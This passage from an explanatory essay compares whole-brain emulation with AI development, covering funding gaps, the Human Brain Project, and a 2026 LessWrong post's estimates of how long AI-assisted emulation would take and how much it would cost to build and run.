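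Tyler's forecast that other methods would succeed well before emulation has been the most accurate so far. Neither route has yet produced a machine that can do everything a person can. But AI already does a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a worm well enough for the emulation to learn.

### Fewer than 500 people

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping fields are included. AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. If emulation received $30 million a year, which is only a rough guess, that borrowing would be about 10,000 times as large.

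AI's lead therefore can't show how the two routes would compare with equal funding. Nobody could have trained the language models of 2026 with only 500 researchers and a few million dollars. More money would also clearly solve some of emulation's problems, since a laboratory with ten times as many microscopes can image about ten times as much tissue.

But AI made progress before it had much funding. Three researchers achieved the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition using two graphics cards made for video games, and most of the money came after results like that. AI could also earn money before it was finished, because even a mediocre translation program is useful, whereas an unfinished emulation, as Tyler pointed out, is not. So AI got more funding partly because it is easier to develop in small steps.

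Brain modelling hasn't always been short of money. The Human Brain Project, a European programme that Markram helped to start, cost about €600 million over ten years and ended in 2023 without emulating a brain, although it had broader aims by then. More money wouldn't let researchers genetically alter people to make their neurons glow, as they do with fish, or put electrodes beside all 86 billion cells. Equal funding would probably have narrowed AI's lead a lot, but it seems unlikely to have reversed it.

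### Could advanced AI finish the job?

A very capable AI might supply the effort that emulation has lacked. In a 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder (the username given by the news aggregator PulseAugur) tried to estimate how long emulation would take with that help. The post's appendices, which contain many of the detailed calculations, were mostly written by Claude, and djbinder calls them rough estimates.

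AI could trace neurons and design experiments very quickly, but it would still have to wait for physical processes. Djbinder allows 3 to 12 months to discover the rules by which neurons respond and change, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory take 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. If done one after another, these steps would take 7 to 20 months. Djbinder thinks it could easily take longer, since a mistake at any stage could mean repeating it.

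The least certain step is discovering how neurons change over hours and days, which depends on the slow chemistry discussed earlier. Djbinder estimates that a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but doesn't know how many would be needed. Scanning one brain in a year might take 16,000 microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet and cost about $4 billion.

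The finished emulation would also be expensive to run. Djbinder estimates that it would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thinking would still cost $8,000, 40 times the professional's rate.

Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, but for the simplest kind of model neuron. Djbinder assumes more detailed neurons and gets a similar number by expecting large savings, mainly from updating a connection only when a signal arrives. Nobody has shown that these savings are possible at the scale of a human brain. If they aren't, djbinder's figures imply at least 200,000 chips, and the cost would rise to $400,000 an hour.
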